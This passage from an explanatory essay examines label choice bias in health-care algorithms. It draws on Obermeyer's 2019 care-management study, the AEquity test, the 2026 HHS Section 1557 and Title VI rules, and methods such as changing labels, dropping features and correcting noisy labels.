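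In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) propose giving the people affected a larger role. They want reviewers to ask whether a target is ethically appropriate, whether a variable measures it, and whether the communities concerned can really contest the answer. They warn that token consultation is easy to produce. Whoever wants to use the data would have to justify the choice. Their proposal goes further than a committee that advises an executive, but they don't test whether it leads to better decisions.

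No statistical test can determine which target is right. The table of ideal and actual targets at least puts the choice in writing, where people can dispute it, but this is of little use to patients unless the organization lets them see the table.

### AEquity: a statistical test for choosing between labels

Obermeyer and colleagues say that no basic automated check can reveal label choice bias. Gulamali and colleagues have developed a partial exception called AEquity. It measures how hard it is for a model to learn the patterns in each group's data. The researchers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and track how its error falls as it trains on data from more patients. They use that curve to estimate how many patients from a group the network needs, and report the number as a base-2 logarithm.

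To compare labels, they used each one to divide patients into high and low risk. They then calculated the AEquity value separately for Black and White patients in each category. A large difference between the two values suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in the two groups, so they recommend the label with the smallest difference.

The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients from the 2019 study's public data, about 3% of the total, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. For patients at high risk by total cost, the difference was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable cost also gave a significant difference. Active chronic conditions gave no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, all three labels gave significant differences, and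 the smallest was for chronic conditions.

The result agrees with the 2019 study, and the test needs little data, so it could be useful before a developer commits to a label. But the researchers already knew which label should perform better. Patients with similar data may also have different levels of need. If the sickest Black and White patients tend to have different illnesses, even a good label could produce a large difference.

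Their second example shows the danger of relying on the test alone. They compared labels for predicting death, using a national health survey, and found a smaller difference between Black and White participants for death within five years (0.60) than within one year (1.00). They called five-year mortality the least biased label. But a doctor deciding who needs end-of-life care soon has little use for a five-year prediction. AEquity can only rank the labels its users supply, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that if the available labels are distorted, experts will have to create better ones.

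### Audits by buyers and regulators

An outsider can draw the diagnostic graph using only the algorithm's scores, each person's group and a measure of the ideal target, without seeing the code or features. Obermeyer's policy proposals depend on this. In the Brookings article, he and his co-authors argue that regulators should ask what information an algorithm ought to provide, and whether it provides that information accurately, both overall and for protected groups. Companies could keep their trade secrets, and regulators would not have to understand every way a model can go wrong.

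In his 2024 Senate testimony, Obermeyer said that public insurance programs such as Medicare and Medicaid should be willing to pay for AI, but should use their power as buyers to set conditions. Developers would have to state exactly what an algorithm predicts, and a company selling a cost predictor could not claim that it predicts "health risks" or "health needs", as many did. The buyer would then have the algorithm's accuracy tested on independent data. He compared this to drug regulation, where a company must name the outcome its drug is supposed to improve and show the effect in a trial.

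A rule that algorithms be named for what they actually predict would be easy to enforce, and it would have exposed the problem with the care-management algorithm before anyone ran a test. Testing is harder, because the hospital usually holds the health data that the auditor needs. An auditor also can't tell why a gap exists from the outputs alone; the researchers in 2019 could work it out because they had the algorithm's features and label.

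Obermeyer disclosed to the senators that he has a stake in this kind of testing. He co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that runs developers' algorithms on its own national dataset and reports how they perform for different groups. The service was free at the time, funded by two foundations, but rules requiring independent tests would increase demand for it. Its tests will reveal label choice bias only if they compare an algorithm's scores with the ideal target, not just the developer's label.

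He also told the senators that many of the biased algorithms from his research were still in use. In June 2026 he discussed the industry's progress since 2019 in an interview with KFF, which emphasized that AI's usefulness and fairness depend on the context of the data.

### The rules in late 2026

The most relevant US rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these include software, paper triage flowcharts, and tools that determine who is eligible for care, so the Emergency Severity Index and the care-management algorithm would probably both count.

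The duty falls on the hospitals and insurers that use a tool. HHS declined to shift it to developers, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate. Plainstamp's *HHS Section 1557 (Patient Care Decision Support Tools)*, a guide for developers, describes this as a search based on a tool's input variables, such as race or age. Such a search can miss label choice bias. The care-management algorithm did not use race, and a hospital could check each of its inputs without asking what the algorithm predicted. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the search would not lead the hospital to draw Obermeyer's graph.

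It is also unclear how firmly HHS will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cited changed priorities, a departmental reorganization and the removal of online guidance. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on race, national origin, age and disability, so the ruling should not affect an audit for racial bias.

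A change to a different civil rights rule may matter more. HHS (2026) announced in July that it was ending *disparate-impact* liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Those regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. The change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Label choice bias is usually unintended, since a developer can pick cost as a label without meaning to harm anyone. Section 1557 has its own regulations but takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and how far a hospital is still liable for an unintended racial gap is unsettled.

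HHS also regulates some developers directly, through its certification program for health records software. Requirements for predictive tools in that software took effect at the end of 2024. In October 2026 HHS finalized a rule that loosens the program, though by less than it first proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). A hospital that wants to know what an algorithm predicts would do better to require that disclosure in its contract than to rely on certification.

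## Whether changing the label matters more than changing the model

A hospital with a biased algorithm can change how the developer fits the model, the features it uses or the patients whose records it learns from. It can also change only the label, and Obermeyer advises starting there. In the *Science* paper, Obermeyer and colleagues write that it is "not required" to change how developers fit an algorithm, for example by using a statistical technique to remove correlations between features and race. In the Playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues tell readers to focus on the target and not on "the variables the algorithm uses to predict it".

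The advice to change the label rests on four premises. Developers fit a model to predict its label as closely as possible. If the label understates one group's needs, a closer fit reproduces the understatement. Removing race from the features doesn't prevent this, because the model can still predict the racial gap in spending from the other features. The records used to detect a bad label often contain a better one.

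Most fairness research has focused on changing the model. Li and colleagues sort the usual techniques into three kinds: transforming the data before training to remove information about group membership, penalizing the model during training for performing unequally across groups, and setting a different cutoff for each group after training. Nearly all of these techniques treat the recorded label as correct. Penalizing unequal cost predictions would have changed little in the care-management algorithm, because Black and White patients with the same score already cost about the same.

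Separate cutoffs could have worked, though. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, patients with four chronic conditions cost $8,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B, so cutoffs of $8,000 and $6,000 would admit patients from both groups at four conditions. But the hospital would need health data to choose those cutoffs, and with enough health data it could train the model to predict health directly. It would also have to openly apply a different standard to each race, which changing the label avoids.

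### Three models trained on different labels

The main evidence for Obermeyer's claim is an experiment in the 2019 study. He and his colleagues trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of their data, excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

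| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new group also had 41% more of the hospital's chronic illness and 27% less of its spending. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance similar, which is a little generous for total cost but fair for avoidable cost. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable cost and the model trained on total cost captured 18.7%, so a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have done almost as well with the chronic conditions label.

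These percentages are lower than the 17.7% and 46.5% from the swapping simulation because the simulation measured something different. The 17.7% is for the commercial algorithm, which its manufacturer trained on national data, and the 14.1% is for a new cost model fitted to this hospital's patients. The 46.5% depended on hindsight, so the fair estimate of the effect of changing the label is the rise from 14.1% to 26.7%.

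Fitting a cost model to local data, with the same kind of label, produced a group with a smaller share of Black patients (14.1% compared with 17.7%). The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways and the researchers tested them on different samples, but it is consistent with the premise that fitting a biased label more closely doesn't help.

The share of Black patients among those selected can't prove on its own that a model is fair, because a label could raise it for bad reasons. The increase in chronic illness among selected patients is better evidence that the new label helps identify the patients the program was meant for. The Playbook overstates the benefit when it says that retrained algorithms "just work better, for everyone", because a program with a fixed number of places can admit sicker patients only by turning away healthier ones.

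The experiment also didn't compare changing the label with making the best available change to the model. Obermeyer and his colleagues showed that changing the label has a large effect, but they never applied a fairness technique to the cost model to see how much of the gap it could close.

### What the doctors added

Doctors might correct a biased score, since they know their patients and made many of the enrollment decisions. Obermeyer and his colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the observations, with groups of the same size chosen by other rules.

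| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they may not have corrected any, because chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than patients drawn at random from those with similar scores. This doesn't prove that the doctors judged badly, because enrollment also depended on where a patient's doctor practiced and whether the patient had continuous insurance. Doctors may also have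 been looking for people who would cooperate with the program, not just the sickest.

The third rule in the table could be a practical compromise. It keeps the original algorithm's scores and the number of patients enrolled at each level, but uses a second model to pick the sickest patients within each level. This achieved most of the improvement. A hospital that can't persuade a vendor to retrain its product could do something similar with its own records.

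### The manufacturer's test

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the features, sample and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

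This comes closest to demonstrating "not required", because the company changed only the label. It also shows that a health system can still consider cost. But the test measured bias in chronic conditions, and the new label included health. If the label measured health by those same conditions, the company partly tested the model on what it had trained it to predict. The paper doesn't report whether the gaps in blood pressure or diabetes control shrank as much, which would have been a more independent check.

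### Patients' pain as a label

Obermeyer also worked on a case where the usual label was an expert's opinion. Black patients with arthritic knees report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress. Another is that the standard grading scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations, misses painful damage in the knee.

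In 2021 Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. They trained it on 25,049 images and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for radiologists' grades explained 9% of that gap, while adjusting for the network's predictions explained 43%. The network also explained twice as much of the income gap in pain as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap.

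This result supports the claim about labels, because a network trained to copy radiologists would have learned to miss whatever they miss. But the study mainly compared a network with human graders, so the label wasn't the only difference. The researchers also trained versions of the network on data without Black patients. These explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, while versions trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times. The new label helped even without Black patients, and including them roughly doubled the benefit.

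The Playbook recommends better data when an algorithm has the right target but learned from an unrepresentative sample, as Obermeyer thinks happened with the pulse oximeter. The knee study suggests that developers will often need to fix both the target and the data.

A better label is often, though not always, already in the data. According to the slides, hospitals have plenty of X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of pain are much harder to find. The work that remains once researchers have such data is described in the slides as "a very straightforward ML problem". The label mattered most in that case partly because getting it was harder than building the model.

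### When leaving out features helps

The advice to ignore the features doesn't always hold when a developer has only a biased label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that a model with fewer features can then predict the ideal target better.

Let Y be the label and Y* the ideal target. A small model uses the features X to predict the label, and a full model also uses some extra features Z. Call their predictions f and g. The full model's average squared error on the ideal target, minus the small model's, is

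E[(g − Y*)²] − E[(f − Y*)²] = V − 2C.

V is the amount of variation in the label that the extra features explain, and it can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the full model's prediction and the ideal target among people with the same X, so it is positive if people with higher predictions from the full model have greater needs. The full model is better only if C is more than half of V, so the small model is better if C is zero or negative and the two models' predictions differ.

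Suppose a group of patients all have the same current illnesses. Half had high medical spending last year, and half had low spending because they struggled to get appointments. Next year's costs, converted into an equivalent number of chronic conditions, will be 4 for the high spenders and 2 for the low spenders. A model that ignores past spending predicts 3 for everyone, while a model that uses it predicts 4 and 2. If all the patients will really have three conditions, the simpler model is exactly right and the other is off by one condition for every patient. The two models predict health equally well if the high spenders will have exactly one more condition than the low spenders, which is half the difference in the cost label. Using past spending improves the predictions only if the difference in health is larger than that.

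When a single extra feature enters the model linearly, the developer should leave it out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the ideal target, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that using more features doesn't hurt if the label differs from the ideal target only by random noise unrelated to the features.

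They tested the idea on the synthetic data from the 2019 study, using two models that both predicted future cost. The full model had 150 predictors, including age, sex, race and past spending, and the small one kept only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The small model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every program size they tried.

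So the features can matter a lot even when the label stays the same. The result also complicates the premise about race. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), including Obermeyer's co-author Mullainathan, argue that hiding race from an algorithm can do harm, and they use a college admissions example to show that including it can increase both equity and efficiency. The Playbook likewise allows race as a feature when the target is right. But with cost as the label, a model given patients' race can learn that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, and lower their scores. Leaving race out of the care-management algorithm didn't remove the bias, but it may have kept the bias from being worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed race together with age, sex and past spending, so their test can't show how much race contributed.

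Obermeyer can fairly reply that a developer needs to know something about the ideal target to decide which features to drop. The researchers could check their small model only because the data included patients' later health. When they applied the method to arrests, where no such data exist, which model was better depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas. They describe collecting data on the ideal target as the most direct solution. If collecting it for everyone is too expensive, they suggest collecting it for a small sample and using that sample to choose the features. Feature selection is therefore most useful where developers can't apply Obermeyer's remedy.

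### Correcting for the label's errors

Another approach keeps the biased label but corrects the model for its known errors. Guerdan and colleagues developed a method of this kind for labels with two values, such as high and low need. Let a be the share of low-need patients whom the label wrongly marks as high-need, and b the share of high-need patients whom it misses. If p is the probability that the label marks a patient as high-need, and q is the probability that the patient really has high need, then

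p = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q), so q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

Treating cost as a label for medical need in the 2019 data gives a = 0.37 and b = 0.38. The formula then divides by 0.25, which multiplies any error in p by four, so the correction needs a lot of data to be reliable.

The basic method also assumes that the label has the same error rates for all kinds of patients, but under label choice bias the rates differ between groups. Suppose cost misses 48% of high-need Black patients (a made-up figure) instead of 38%. For a Black patient with p = 0.445, the formula with shared error rates gives a 30% chance of high need, when the right answer is 50%. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can be combined with others that allow error rates to vary, but someone would still have to estimate the rates for each group, from health data or from further assumptions. A new fitting technique can therefore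 help, and this one is a real alternative to changing the label, but it still requires finding out where the label is wrong.

### Need and benefit

Chronic conditions may be the wrong target too, because the patients with the greatest needs may not be the ones a care-management program would help most.

Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission without the program and 55% with it, while another has a 40% chance without it and 20% with it. An algorithm that predicts need will choose the first patient, even though the program would help the second four times as much. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from education. A student likely to leave college because of a move to another city will gain less from extra support than one who is failing classes.

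The best-known trial of care management found almost no difference in readmissions. In Camden, New Jersey, a team led by the economist Amy Finkelstein randomly assigned 800 hospital patients with complex needs and frequent admissions to either an intensive program or usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the program and 61.7% of the others had returned to the hospital. The trial, published in 2020, tested a different program from the one in the 2019 study, and some patients may have benefited even though the average effect was about zero. But it shows that very sick patients don't automatically benefit from extra coordination. If a program doesn't help them, choosing them for it more fairly won't improve their health.

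Obermeyer can answer that this argument is about the target and so supports his view of where to look first. But he can't offer benefit as a replacement label, because medical records don't contain it. To predict it for individual patients, a health system would need a model that estimates the effect of treatment, either from a randomized trial or from past records under further assumptions. Predicting the right target here therefore requires a different kind of model, and retraining the old one on another column of the same data isn't enough.

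### The unequal care behind the data

In a commentary that *Science* published in the same issue as the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin connected the spending gap to a history of segregated hospitals and unequal insurance. She argued that the gap shows that the health system values Black patients less, rather than simply that they cost less. A better label can help identify patients who have been denied care, but it doesn't change the conditions that led to the denial.

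Wang and colleagues make the same point about technical fixes in general, saying these "do nothing to change the underlying conditions". This is slightly too strong for a care-management program, because the program provides care through extra nursing and appointments, and a new label would send more of it to people who had gone without. Obermeyer and his colleagues also attributed the average gap of $1,801 a year to poverty, mistrust and discrimination, and never suggested that an algorithm could fix these. But the program enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, so almost all of the patients behind that gap would get nothing from a better way of choosing who enrolls.

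### Other flaws in deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues think a mismatched target is one of seven flaws that recur when organizations use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. The other six are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, training data rarely match the people an algorithm is used on, social outcomes are hard to predict, performance differs between groups, people can't effectively contest decisions, and people change their behavior to get a better score. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

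One of their eight case studies is Impact Pro, the product behind the 2019 study. They report concrete evidence of two flaws, the mismatched target and unrepresentative training data, and partial evidence of the other five. A new label would directly address only the mismatched target. It could even make strategic behavior easier, because a doctor could record more diagnoses to get a patient into the program.

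This is a serious challenge to the view that the label is the whole problem, though Obermeyer doesn't hold that view. His best response is to ask what would replace the algorithm. A hospital with too few places has to choose patients somehow, and in the 2019 data the actual enrollment decisions reached no more illness than a random draw among patients with similar scores. Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including simple eligibility rules, a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, and enough places for everyone who qualifies, which would remove the need to rank patients. A lottery would be easier to explain to patients than a risk score, but it could miss many of the sickest. The random draw in the 2019 data reached 3.4% of all chronic conditions, while the model trained on health reached 7.6% with the same number of places.
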